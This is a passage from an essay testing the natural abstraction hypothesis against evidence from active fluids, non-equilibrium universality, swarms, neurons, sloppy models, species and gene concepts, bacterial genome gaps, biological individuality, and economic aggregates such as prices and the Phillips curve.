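A familiar quantity can also describe something different when a system is out of equilibrium. An active fluid consists of particles that propel themselves, such as bacteria or microscopic beads powered by a chemical fuel. In *Pressure is not a state function for generic active fluids*, Solon, Fily and colleagues (2014) asked whether the force these particles exert on a wall depends only on the fluid, as it does for a gas.

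They started from an equation for the probability that a particle is at a given place and pointing in a given direction. From it, they added up the force on the particles between the middle of the fluid and the far side of the wall. Most details of the wall cancel out of the result, but a term for the torque that turns each particle as it arrives does not. An elongated swimmer that hits a wall tends to swing round and lie along it, after which it pushes less. For elliptical particles and a springy wall, the pressure is approximately

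P = P₀ (1 − e⁻ˣ)/x, with x = λμκ/D.

Here P₀ is the pressure of spherical particles with the same density and speed, λ is the stiffness of the wall, κ measures how elongated the particles are, μ measures how easily they turn, and D measures how fast their direction drifts at random. If μ, κ and D are all 1, the pressure is 63% of P₀ on a wall of stiffness 1 but only 25% on a wall of stiffness 4. The pressure of water at equilibrium does not depend on the wall, even though water molecules aren't spherical either.

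The team then simulated 10,000 particles in a box with a movable partition, which had a stiffness of 1 on its left face and 4 on its right. The partition stayed in the centre when the particles were spheres that did not interact, but when they were ellipses it moved to the right and compressed the fluid there. According to the formula, it should stop when the right side is about 2.6 times as dense as the left.

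Even without torque from the wall, the pressure depends on the wall if the particles align with their neighbours or if they slow down in a crowd, as some bacteria do. Spheres that only repel one another at short range keep an ordinary equation of state, but Solon and colleagues regard them as an exception that is easy to simulate but hard to make in the lab. Every experimental system they knew of had some interaction that depends on orientation.

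*Pressure in active matter* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test with small disks on a vibrating plate. A flexible chain separated self-propelled disks from passive ones, and the experimenters adjusted the numbers of disks until the chain was straight. When they used a chain with beads of a different size, the two sides no longer balanced. Yu and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't measure pressure in the interior, so it doesn't rule out a well-defined pressure there. They also describe a recent proposal for an "intrinsic pressure" that balances even when particles align or sense crowding, although earlier work had argued that no such definition can be universal.

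This is a real but limited failure for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two observers with different gauges would measure different pressures in the same fluid, so the pressure depends on both the fluid and the gauge. A short summary is still possible if it includes a few facts about the gauge. Sometimes another property of the fluid can replace pressure. If spherical swimmers that don't interact move five times faster in one half of a container than in the other, they settle at one fifth of the density there and press five times as hard, but density multiplied by speed is the same everywhere.

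### Universality without equilibrium

Some large-scale laws don't depend on microscopic details even far from equilibrium. The best-tested case is directed percolation, a class of transitions between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself. In an epidemic, for example, infected people infect others or recover, and once nobody is infected the disease can't return. Physicists call a state that the system can't leave an absorbing state. Janssen and Grassberger conjectured that all continuous transitions into a single absorbing state have the same critical exponents if there are no extra symmetries or conservation laws.

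Takeuchi, Kuroda and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Experimental realization of directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals*. They applied a voltage to a layer of liquid crystal 0.012 mm thick. At high voltages, the layer has two kinds of turbulence, the second of which contains a dense tangle of defects. Patches of the second kind spread into their surroundings or die away, but practically never appear by themselves, so the first kind acts as the absorbing state. Above a critical voltage V_c of 34.856 volts, the patches persist, and the area they cover grows as a power of V² − V_c². The measured exponent was 0.59 ± 0.04, and the theory predicts 0.583.

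The team measured twelve exponents in all, and every one agreed with directed percolation. Experiments over the previous two decades had given mixed results, probably in part because they were too small. The largest of them had room for 169 independent units, while this one had about 2.7 million. So a fluid whose detailed motion has no short description can still follow a simple law for how much of it is in a given state.

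Later simulations have found exponents consistent with the same class in less familiar matter. *Self-sustained patchy turbulence in shear-thinning active fluids* (2024) reports them in an active fluid that becomes runnier as it flows, and *Directed percolation transition to active turbulence driven by non-reciprocal forces* (2025) reports them in a glassy solid whose particles push on one another without an equal push back. The solid starts to flow at a definite driving strength, but random noise would make the change gradual and dependent on how long one waits, much as in an ordinary glass.

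Driving can even create a regularity that equilibrium lacks. In *Fully developed active turbulence defined through a non-equilibrium phase transition*, Bonn, Ma and colleagues (2026) filmed two fluids, a layer of protein filaments and molecular motors and a dense suspension of swimming bacteria. They traced the lines that separate clockwise from anticlockwise flow. Such random curves are classified by a number, also written κ. It is 3 for the borders between up and down regions in a critical Ising magnet and 6 for the borders of clusters in ordinary percolation, where sites are filled at random. Both fluids gave a κ of about 6 when fuel or oxygen was plentiful, but neither did when it was scarce, although the flows looked the same to the eye. In a related simulation, random forcing produced the pattern only if it violated detailed balance.

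Theory has had mixed success with flocks. Jentsch and Lee list many new universality classes discovered since 2015, but the basic flocking phase, which theorists thought they had solved in 1995, is still unsolved. In 2012 John Toner realised that fluctuations in the birds' speed, which had seemed safe to ignore because they die out quickly, are tied to the density. Eliminating them properly produces extra terms that matter as much as the ones already in the theory. A fast variable can therefore change the form of the large-scale law. A flock whose members are born and die has a simpler theory than one with fixed numbers, because its density is not conserved. The density is then no longer a slow variable, so the large-scale theory can leave it out.

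### Swarms and neurons

Evidence from living animals is harder to interpret. In a swarm of midges, each insect's velocity is correlated with those of others far away. Larger correlated regions take longer to change, and the time grows as the region's length to the power z. *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions* (2021) used renormalization to predict z = 1.35, close to the measured 1.37 ± 0.11 and well below the value of about 2 for ordinary magnets.

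Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026) note in *Whodunnit?* that the same theory does poorly on another exponent, predicting ν = 0.748 where field measurements give 0.35 ± 0.1. Another way of fitting the field data also lowers z to 1.16 ± 0.12. They favour a model in which each midge is drawn to the swarm's centre as well as aligning with its neighbours, and *Collective animal motion* (2026) reports a z of about 1.15 from a model of that kind. The field data can't easily settle which model is right because the swarms varied too little in size. They contained between 69 and 781 midges, so if they were equally dense, the largest was only a little over twice as wide as the smallest. By comparison, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that the best tests of scaling at equilibrium cover a factor of a million with better than 1% precision.

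In brains, it is also harder to decide which units to average together, because a neuron may connect to distant cells as readily as to near ones. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, grouped cells by correlation instead of distance. They recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track, paired the cells whose activity was most correlated, summed the activity of each pair, and repeated the process with the pairs.

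If neurons were independent, the negative logarithm of the probability that a whole cluster is silent would grow in proportion to the cluster's size. It instead grew as the size to the power 0.87, so a cluster of 256 cells was silent far more often than 256 independent cells would be. The distribution of activity also settled into a fixed shape that was not a bell curve, which in a magnet would suggest a critical point. The exponents were the same in three mice within the error bars, although no neuron in one mouse corresponds to a particular neuron in another.

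Later work found a more ordinary explanation. Many hippocampal cells are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in certain places. Meshulam and colleagues had simulated independent place cells and found no scaling. Briguglio, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity*, used 40-metre tracks, on which some cells fire in many more places than others. Simulated cells with the same variety reproduced the exponents without influencing one another. The exponents also changed with the length of track and the number of cells analysed, in both the recordings and the model, which would be unexpected in a truly scale-free system. *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (2020) had already obtained similar scaling from cells that share hidden inputs.

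The method still has some value. In *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*, Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025) tested it on two simulated networks with known critical points. When they matched the time intervals to the firing rate, they found scaling only near those points, but badly chosen intervals produced false signs of criticality. The networks had no place cells, so the test doesn't resolve the difficulty that Briguglio and colleagues raised.

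The explanation that undermines the claim of criticality supports natural latents better than criticality would. In the place-cell model, neurons are independent once the mouse's position is known, so position satisfies the mediation condition. It also satisfies the redundancy condition, because any large group of neurons reveals roughly where the mouse is. Position is therefore an approximate natural latent between two large groups of cells, and it is a variable that people already use. A brain at a critical point would have no such short summary, for the same reason that a critical magnet has none.

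### Few parameters matter

Models with many adjustable parameters provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose particles hop along a line, with left and right equally likely. Under one rule, each particle hops one place at every step. Under another, it stays put three times in four and otherwise hops two places. A single step is often enough to tell the rules apart. After 100 steps, both produce nearly the same bell curve, about 10 places wide, and distinguishing them would require observing tens of thousands of particles. Only the average drift and the rate of spreading still matter.

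Machta, Chachra and colleagues measured this effect in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) using the Fisher information, which is how much a change in a parameter alters the probabilities of what an observer sees. In a hopping model, all seven parameters were equally easy to measure after one step, but after several steps some were much easier to measure than others. An Ising magnet with thirteen parameters behaved similarly when the observer saw only widely spaced spins. Only the two variables relevant under renormalization, temperature and magnetic field, remained easy to measure.

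The same hierarchy appears in a model of chemical signalling in cells, where some combinations of parameters would take ten billion times more data to measure than the most important one. Researchers call such models sloppy. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) suggests that sloppiness is why we can understand a complicated world. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) develops the link between sloppiness and renormalization.

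Sloppiness is encouraging because it doesn't require equilibrium or a known conservation law, but it has limits. Machta and colleagues say that the hierarchy appears only when experiments probe collective behaviour, and would vanish if someone measured each parameter separately. They add that many fields outside physics lack the clear separation of scales that explains it in their two examples. A system with few important parameters may also have many important variables. A cell's chemistry, for example, might obey a law with three adjustable numbers and still need hundreds of concentrations to describe its present state. And if many parameter settings fit equally well, a good fit reveals little about the mechanism, as *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) warns.

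### Details that living things preserve

Living things also protect details that chaos would otherwise destroy, which a commenter raised as an objection to Wentworth's account of chaos. Genes can have almost arbitrary effects, and they survive noise because cells copy them digitally. People deliberately do something similar when they put a vase in a house and lock the door. In these cases, far more survives than a few conserved quantities.

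The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying up to two bits of information. No conservation law protects them. Cells keep the sequence intact by using energy to copy and repair it, and they make only about one mistake per billion letters each time they divide. Here the same flow of energy that removed the conserved quantities maintains a very long record.

On Wentworth's definition, however, that record can itself be an abstraction, since a summary may describe only a small part of a system. The genome meets one of the conditions for a natural latent unusually well, since a blood or skin cell reveals nearly all of it. It meets the other only partly, because distant tissues also share an age, a diet and hormones. At six billion bits, the genome is still far shorter than a description of every atom in a body. Wentworth accepts that chaos alone does not yield all human abstractions,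 but maintains that the broader idea of information relevant at a distance does. He treats the length of the summary as an empirical question.

This answers the objection but somewhat weakens the original argument. A physicist on another planet could work out that an isolated gas conserves energy without ever seeing the gas, but would have to sequence a mouse to learn its genome. Physics explains why DNA can store a sequence, but which sequence it stores depends on history, whether or not "gene" names a well-defined kind of thing. Observers with access to the same copies will agree about the stored information, but they will read those copies only if they need to predict something that depends on them. Similarly, if an agent writes down the result of a coin toss and keeps it in a safe for fifty years, the record will outlast nearly everything else about that day, but it will matter only to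 someone who will open the safe or deal with someone who has.

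## Are species, organisms and genes natural summaries?

The copying that preserves a genome inside one body also preserves it across a species. Wentworth uses this to explain how a species of tree could be a natural abstraction. Someone who has sequenced one oak can predict nearly all the DNA of another oak of the same species a thousand kilometres away, even if the two trees never affect each other, because a chain of ancestors carried the same sequence to both. Biologists had a concept of this shared sequence long before they could read it, so people can use a natural latent without knowing its value. The sequence helps predict distant things only because there are many trees. Wentworth notes that if the Earth were destroyed and one tree survived, much of its DNA would no longer help predict anything far away.

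The shared sequence therefore looks redundant, since it can be read from any one oak. It is less clear that the species is the natural unit, rather than some larger or smaller group.

### A test with twenty loci

Suppose two populations of an organism with one copy of each chromosome differ at 20 independent places in the genome, or loci. Each locus has two variants, one found in 90% of the first population and 10% of the second. A biologist picks a population by tossing a coin, sequences one organism from it, and guesses that it came from the population whose more common variants it carries at most of the loci.

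With one locus, the guess would be wrong 10% of the time. With 20 loci, each a single letter of DNA, a standard bound puts the error below ½ × (2√(0.9 × 0.1))²⁰ = ½ × 0.6²⁰, or about 2 in 100,000, and the exact figure is about 4 in a million. The genome leaves about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about the population. If the organisms are unrelated, the population also mediates between them, because one genome gives no further information about another once the population is known. The population is therefore an excellent natural latent.

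The same calculation applies to two genera, two valleys or two strains in neighbouring flasks. Suppose the first population is a species living in two valleys, whose inhabitants differ in the same way at 20 other loci. One genome then reveals both the species and the valley. If the biologist always takes two organisms from the same valley, the valley is the natural latent between them, because the species alone doesn't account for what they share at those 20 loci. If the biologist picks a valley separately for each organism, the species is the natural latent, because neither organism reveals where the other came from. Redundancy is easy to obtain at many nested levels, and how the biologist draws the sample determines which level also mediates.

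The everyday concept of a tree has a similar problem. Two firs have far more in common than being trees, so "tree" does not mediate between them. One commenter on Wentworth's work suggested comparing kinds of tree instead of individual trees, and treating "tree" as a summary of what fir, acacia, elm and other kinds have in common.

Families make mediation even harder. Suppose two organisms from the first population are siblings, and each copied every locus at random from one of the same two parents. They have an even chance of copying the same parent at any locus, so they match more often than two unrelated members would. Even when the biologist knows the population, one sibling's genome gives about 0.11 bits of information about the other's at each locus, or 2.2 bits over all 20, while the population itself is only one bit of information. First cousins share about 0.18 bits over all 20 loci,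 and more distant relatives share less, but every member of a population is related to the others to some degree.

Wentworth and Lorell avoid part of this difficulty by comparing large random samples instead of individuals. A single dog may have three legs, but two samples of a thousand dogs will both show that dogs usually have four. Averaging over a thousand dogs also means that any one family has little effect on the result. But someone has to decide which animals to sample, and biologists have several rules for that.

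### Where species concepts disagree

The biological species concept groups populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. The phylogenetic concept defines a species as the smallest distinguishable branch of the family tree. The ecological concept groups organisms that share a niche. For bacteria, such a group is usually what *Recombination of ecologically and evolutionarily significant loci maintains genetic cohesion* calls an ecotype, a genetic lineage with a defined niche. All three concepts group lions in the same way.

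Greenish warblers are harder to classify. They live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations on the southern side interbreed, but the two forms that meet in Siberia, to the north, rarely do. Biologists could count one species by following the chain of interbreeding, or two by looking at the birds in Siberia. Neither classification is a good mediator, because each population resembles its neighbours more than it resembles populations farther round the ring. A bird's position on the ring would be a better summary than any species name.

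The species concepts also disagree about some species that hybridize. Hart, Moran and Ochman (2025), in *Genomic divergence across the tree of life*, compared the protein-coding genes of 762 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms with nuclei. Two of their fruit flies, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, interbreed occasionally where their ranges overlap. A strict version of the biological concept would count them as one species, yet they remain distinct. They share about 99.2% of the letters in these genes, compared with at least 99.6% within a species. The paper also cites an estimate that in about one animal species in ten, some members are more closely related to another species than to the rest of their own. Under the phylogenetic concept, these species would have to be split or merged, while the biological concept can keep them as they are.

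Interbreeding can't define species that reproduce without sex. The springtail *Folsomia candida*, a tiny soil animal, mostly reproduces this way. Its most different members matched at only 92.6% of letters, the lowest figure for any invertebrate in the study, and biologists now think it contains several unrecognised species. The phylogenetic concept still applies to such animals, but every branch contains smaller branches, and without interbreeding there is no obvious place to stop dividing.

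Bacteria also reproduce without sex, but they take up genes from one another, sometimes from distant relatives. According to *Insights from 20 years of bacterial genome sequencing*, a single *E. coli* genome has about 5,000 genes. About two thirds of these occur in every strain, but the genome contains less than 10% of all the genes found in the species, so one bacterium is a poor guide to the genes that strains don't share. Family trees built from different genes also disagree, because genes can have different histories. Hart and colleagues note that related bacteria may go on exchanging their most similar genes, such as those for the cell's protein-making machinery, long after they have stopped exchanging others.

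Each species concept supports claim (a), that a good short summary exists, for a particular kind of prediction. Interbreeding predicts where a new mutation can spread, ancestry predicts unsequenced DNA, and a niche predicts where an organism can live. The hard cases count against claim (b), that the summary is unique, unless we first specify which of these predictions matters.

### The gap near 95%

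A gap in the genetic differences between organisms could single out one level without relying on any of these concepts. Microbiologists have looked for one using average nucleotide identity, the percentage of matching letters in the genes that two genomes share. *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries* (Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues, 2018) calculated it for about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms without nuclei. Only 0.2% of the 8 billion comparisons gave an identity between 83% and 95%.

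The 95% line also matched existing species names well. About 98.5% of pairs with the same name were above it, and 93.1% of pairs above it had the same name. Most of the exceptions paired *E. coli* with *Shigella*, which causes dysentery and has kept its own name although its genome falls within the range of *E. coli*.

Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, argued that biased sampling could produce the gap. They simulated a family tree of 3,000 bacteria that branched at a constant rate, with no species boundaries. Only 0.11% of pairs were between 83% and 95% similar, because most pairs in any large tree are distant relatives. When they gave 30 of the bacteria two nearly identical genomes each, a second peak appeared near 100%.

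Real databases contain many such near-copies, because laboratories repeatedly sequence dangerous or useful bacteria. The 2018 data included over 5,000 *E. coli* genomes, which alone account for about 25 million comparisons, more than the 17 million in the whole gap. When Murray and colleagues used the two most different genomes from each of 397 species, the peak near 100% flattened. In a set of 3,000 genomes chosen for variety, only 73.4% of the same-species pairs fell above the 95% line, and 16.7% of the pairs above it had different species names.

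These results show that the 0.2% figure is not evidence for a boundary, since a tree without boundaries gives an even lower figure, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule one out. Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied that choosing the most different members of each species is also biased sampling. They relied instead on DNA fragments taken directly from seawater, soil and guts, which avoids the bias towards bacteria that people choose to grow. When researchers compare every fragment in a sample with one reference genome, they usually find many close matches, many distant ones, and few between 85% and 95%. In one sample from 1,000 metres down in the Gulf of Mexico, matches near 95% were less than a tenth as common as matches above 98%.

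This is better evidence, but it comes from one habitat at a time. Rodriguez-R and colleagues describe ocean archaea that form a distinct cluster at each depth. Comparing one genome from each depth would give identities from 89% to nearly 100%, with no clear gap. They answer that populations adapted to different depths should count as different species. That is reasonable under the ecological species concept, but it makes the boundary partly a matter of definition, because a genome of intermediate similarity can always be placed in its own species. In some groups the gap does extend beyond a single habitat. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* found distinct clusters in combined samples from lakes on different continents.

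Newer studies have found gaps at other percentages. *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage* reports a gap between about 86% and 91% among 105 single-cell genomes from SAR11, a very abundant group of ocean bacteria. In the cyanobacterium *Nostoc*, *Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage* reports one gap near 86% and a mixture of gaps and continuous variation elsewhere. A September 2026 study, *Life in sediments fosters 'sexual' speciation in the Shewanella baltica complex*, found about half of its comparisons between 94.5% and 95.6%, almost exactly at the usual cutoff. Most of these involved bacteria from sediment, and no *Shewanella* genome in the public database had fallen in that range. We would expect surprises like this if Murray and colleagues' objection is right.

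There is also a gap within species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* analysed 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species and found only about a third as many genome pairs with 99.2% to 99.8% identity as an even spread would give. So even a clear gap at 95% would not make the species the only natural level.

Physical processes can explain why such gaps form. Bacteria swap in a stretch of foreign DNA much more easily when it closely matches their own. Exchange therefore erases small differences between genomes, while larger differences reduce exchange and keep growing. Conrad, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness*, looked for this process in *Salinibacter ruber*, a bacterium that lives in salt ponds. In several pairs of genomes, exchange had removed three to five times as many differences as new mutations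 had added over the same period. Members of the same group also became more or less common at the same times, which suggests that they shared a niche. Conrad and colleagues found similar patterns in *E. coli* and concluded that gene exchange combined with a shared way of life holds these groups together.

This mechanism does not fix the gap at 95%, because bacteria differ in how closely DNA must match before they can exchange it. When Hart and colleagues defined species by gene exchange, about 30% of the well-sampled bacterial species had members less than 95% alike. In animals and plants, incompatibility between as few as two genes can stop interbreeding, so separate species can be more than 95% alike. Humans and chimpanzees match at 99.1% of letters in the genes compared, so a 95% rule would put them in one species. Of the 762 species that Hart and colleagues studied, 633 had members that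 were all at least 99% alike. In 23 of 173 pairs of closely related species, there was practically no gap between the differences within a species and the differences between the two species.

The bacterial evidence therefore supports claim (a) well in many groups. It supports (b) much less strongly, because the gap falls in different places in different groups, occurs at more than one level, and sometimes depends on where people collect samples.

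### Groves, colonies and lichens

Even a single organism, such as a dog, fails the strict form of redundancy, because no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Wentworth agrees that the strict condition is wrong for most everyday concepts and would like to replace it with something looser, such as being able to recognise the dog from almost any random 2% of its atoms. The obvious version of this doesn't work, because one can scramble information so that any 2% of a system's variables reveals it but any smaller share reveals nothing. Cells are better parts to use than atoms, because almost every cell in a dog contains the dog's genome.

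The genome does not always identify a single organism, though. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical stems that grew from a shared root system. A geneticist would count one tree where a forester would count thousands. A siphonophore, such as the Portuguese man o' war, grows from one fertilised egg into a chain or cluster of bodies. Each body is built like a complete small animal but does only one job, such as catching food, digesting it or reproducing. Their shared genome and mutual dependence suggest a single individual, but their anatomy suggests a colony.

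A lichen has the opposite problem, since it consists of a fungus and either an alga or a photosynthetic bacterium, each with its own genome. Whether the lichen has a natural latent that covers the whole partnership depends on the choice of parts. Neither genome is redundant across single cells, because a fungal cell does not contain the alga's DNA, but both are redundant across small pieces of the lichen, because every piece contains both partners.

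*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining an individual without reference to genomes, as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Let S be the collection's present state, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its surroundings. The theory distinguishes three forms of individuality. The organismal form is I(S;S′), the information that S gives about S′. The colonial form is I(S;S′|E), which counts only the information that the surroundings do not already supply. The driven form is I(E;S′|S), the information that the surroundings add.

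A system with two states, 0 and 1, shows how the three measures differ. In each case below, both states are equally likely and the surroundings also have two states. The scores are in bits.

| How the next state arises | Organismal | Colonial | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps its state, and the surroundings are unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The system keeps its state, and the surroundings always match it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
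| The system copies the surroundings, which are unrelated to its present state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The next state is 1 if the system and its unrelated surroundings differ, and 0 if they match | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two cases the system follows the same rule, but its colonial score falls from 1 to 0 because its surroundings change. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) lists the score's dependence on the observed data as a limitation of the theory. A biologist who watched a siphonophore only in calm water might measure a different degree of individuality from one who also watched it in storms.

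The theory also requires someone to choose the variables. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that the theory can identify an individual without referring to cell walls or reproduction, but it needs the joint probabilities of the system and its surroundings over time. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. Ten variables give 1,022 candidate divisions, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

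Many of these candidates may score well. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the theory to simulated ecosystems, counts a group of species as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. Such a test needs some correction for size, because the organismal score itself never falls when variables are added to the system. Without a correction, the whole world would always have the highest score.

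Exact copies create a further difficulty, because the content of one copy reveals the content of the other. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, counts two copies as separate individuals if changing one affects its own future but not the other's. Doubrovinski applies this test to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour according to fixed rules. Under one simple rule, a square pattern q cells wide always splits into four separate individuals within q steps.

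A forester could apply this to Pando by cutting or watering one stem and seeing which others respond. Stems that still share working roots would belong together, and stems whose connections had decayed would count as separate individuals with the same genome. Both the root connections and the shared genome are facts about the grove. Genetic identity predicts which stems will be vulnerable to the same disease, and root connections predict which will suffer in the same local drought. Organisms such as dogs are easy to count because the genome, the skin and the flow of nutrients nearly always mark the same boundary. They therefore support both existence and uniqueness, while groves, siphonophores and lichens support only existence.

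### Two definitions of a gene

Cells protect the genome from noise, but that doesn't determine where one gene ends and the next begins. Molecular biologists usually define a gene as a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a particular protein or working RNA molecule. The evolutionary biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins instead defined it as any stretch of a chromosome that lasts enough generations for natural selection to act on it.

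The molecular definition works well for predicting what a cell can make, but it doesn't always give a gene sharp boundaries. Cells can join the pieces of one gene in different ways, and the fruit-fly gene *Dscam* can in principle yield over 38,000 proteins. Control regions can also lie far from the sequence they control. In mammals, a region that switches on one gene in the growing limbs is nearly a million DNA letters away, and biologists can include it in the gene or leave it out depending on what they want to explain.

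On the evolutionary definition, the length of a gene depends on how many generations it must survive intact. When animals make eggs and sperm, matching chromosomes swap segments. In humans, a cut falls at any given DNA letter roughly once in 100 million generations. A stretch of L letters survives g generations uncut with a probability of about e^(−Lg/100,000,000). For 10,000 letters, this is 90% over 1,000 generations but only about 1 in 20,000 over 100,000 generations. To have the same chance of surviving 100 times as many generations, a stretch has to be 100 times shorter. Cuts cluster in certain places, which creates some natural boundaries, but these need not match where a molecular gene starts and ends.

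In bacteria, the two definitions sometimes pick out units of similar size. In Conrad and colleagues' study, most of the stretches of DNA that *Salinibacter ruber* had exchanged were between 1,000 and 3,000 letters long, and a typical bacterial gene has about 1,000. But a lineage that never exchanged DNA would inherit its whole chromosome as one piece, and so would have a single gene on the evolutionary definition, even though it made thousands of different proteins. Both definitions identify real units that different laboratories can check, but neither can replace the other, so genes support (a) more strongly than (b).

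### Clusters held together by mechanisms

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account of natural kinds that allows for exceptions and borderline cases. In his account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. Interbreeding, shared development and natural selection keep the typical properties of dogs together, and gene exchange and a shared niche do the same for *Salinibacter ruber*.

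The mechanism gives a reason to expect that the members of a group will share properties nobody has examined yet. A natural latent doesn't give that reason, because mediation and redundancy describe what the members share, whatever the cause. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and saw cells, they concluded that trees are made of cells, and they still counted the same plants as trees.

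Finding a cluster still requires choosing which properties to measure. One critic argued that this makes Wentworth's account circular, because people know to compare fur and genomes only if they already have some idea of what a dog is. Wentworth replied that the circle is harmless. A clustering program uses its current groups to estimate what each group is like, then uses those estimates to revise the groups. Usually only a few groupings are consistent with both steps. Wentworth also expects most reasonable choices of properties to give the same clusters.

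That is plausible for dogs and cats, which differ in almost everything one might measure, but less reliable for bacteria. Jain and colleagues note that the genes found in all bacteria change so slowly that studies based on them have often found no clear boundaries between close relatives, although whole genomes from the same groups may show a gap.

Pluralists accept that such clusters exist but deny that there is a single correct set of them. Marc Ereshefsky argues that the groups biologists call species have too little in common to form one kind. Mating holds some together, gene exchange or natural selection holds others together, and some are only branches of a family tree. This objection is compatible with Boyd's account of any particular species, because "greenish warbler" or "*E. coli*" might be a good summary even if "species" is not.

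John Dupré goes further and argues that many classifications of the same organisms, including everyday ones, can be equally real. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so grouping it with the cow is better for predicting its DNA, while grouping it with the salmon is better for working out where to find it. Both groupings depend on facts about lungfish that anyone could check, and the everyday word "fish" matches the second grouping.

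## Do prices, GDP and other social totals stay valid once people act on them?

People can learn how others describe them and change what they do, whereas a lungfish has the same DNA and habits whether biologists group it with cows or with salmon. Economists summarise millions of people's decisions with a few totals, such as a price, an inflation rate, or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The best of these totals carry information over long distances, much as a temperature does, but others fail when a government begins to rely on them.

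### What a price tells a stranger

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, imagines that tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Most users of tin don't need to know which. Suppose the price rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A manufacturer who could do the same job with another material for $33 will switch, while one whose substitute costs $50 will keep buying tin. The switch raises demand for the substitute, so its other users soon economise too, even if they have never bought tin and don't know what caused the shortage.

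Like a natural latent, the price can be read in many places, since you can work out the other dealers' prices from any one dealer's quotation, apart from transport costs. Hayek compares the price system to telecommunications, with producers watching a few pointers as an engineer watches dials. He adds that even a single planner who knew everything would have to calculate similar rates of exchange between goods, because otherwise each small change would mean solving the whole allocation problem again. This is an argument for claim (c), that capable observers will use the summary, but only for observers with scarce resources to allocate.

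The price does less well at mediation. If a strike closed the mine, tin will probably become cheaper when the miners return, but if the ore ran out, tin may stay expensive. A manufacturer deciding whether to rebuild a factory needs to know which happened and can't tell from today's price. The price is a good summary for deciding how much tin to buy this week, but it is less useful for forecasting next year.

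Hayek thought that economic totals stay steady because people constantly adjust, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. This is similar to a cell repairing its DNA. In a gas, totals are steady because the irregular motions of 10²² atoms cancel out, but Hayek thought an economy has too few parts for that. If people have a reason to adjust differently, a total may behave differently too.

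### A trade-off that disappears when a government uses it

Inflation tends to be higher when output is high and unemployment is low, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. By the 1960s, large statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted past data.

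Suppose that output responds only to surprise inflation:

output above normal (%) = 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

For decades, inflation has averaged 2% with unpredictable ups and downs, and people have expected 2%. In years when it reached 4%, output was 1% above normal, and in years when it was zero, output was 1% below. An economist who plots output against inflation finds a reliable line with a slope of 0.5. According to that line, raising average inflation from 2% to 6% should add 2 points to output every year. It may do so in the first year. But once people expect 6%, it no longer surprises them and the gain disappears. Returning to 2% before people expect it would lower output by 2 points.

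Lucas derives the slope from what sellers can observe. A seller sees the price of their own product rise but does not yet know whether other prices have risen too. If only this product has become dearer, it pays to make more of it, but if everything has, it doesn't. The seller's best guess attributes to the product itself a share

θ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of any unexpected rise, where τ² is the variance of changes in relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, θ is 0.5. If sellers produce 1% more for every 1% by which they think their relative price has risen, the slope is 0.5 as well. Now suppose erratic policy doubles the typical surprise in the general price level. This makes σ² four times as large, so θ and the slope fall to 0.2. A change of policy can therefore alter the slope of the line as well as its position.

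Adding past inflation to the equation does not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of any change in inflation carries over to the next year, and people know this. In the same imaginary economy, the economist will then find a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. Economists at the time commonly added such coefficients to find the long-run trade-off. Here the sum is 0.2, so a permanent 4-point rise in inflation would appear to raise output by 0.8 points, although the true long-run gain is still zero.

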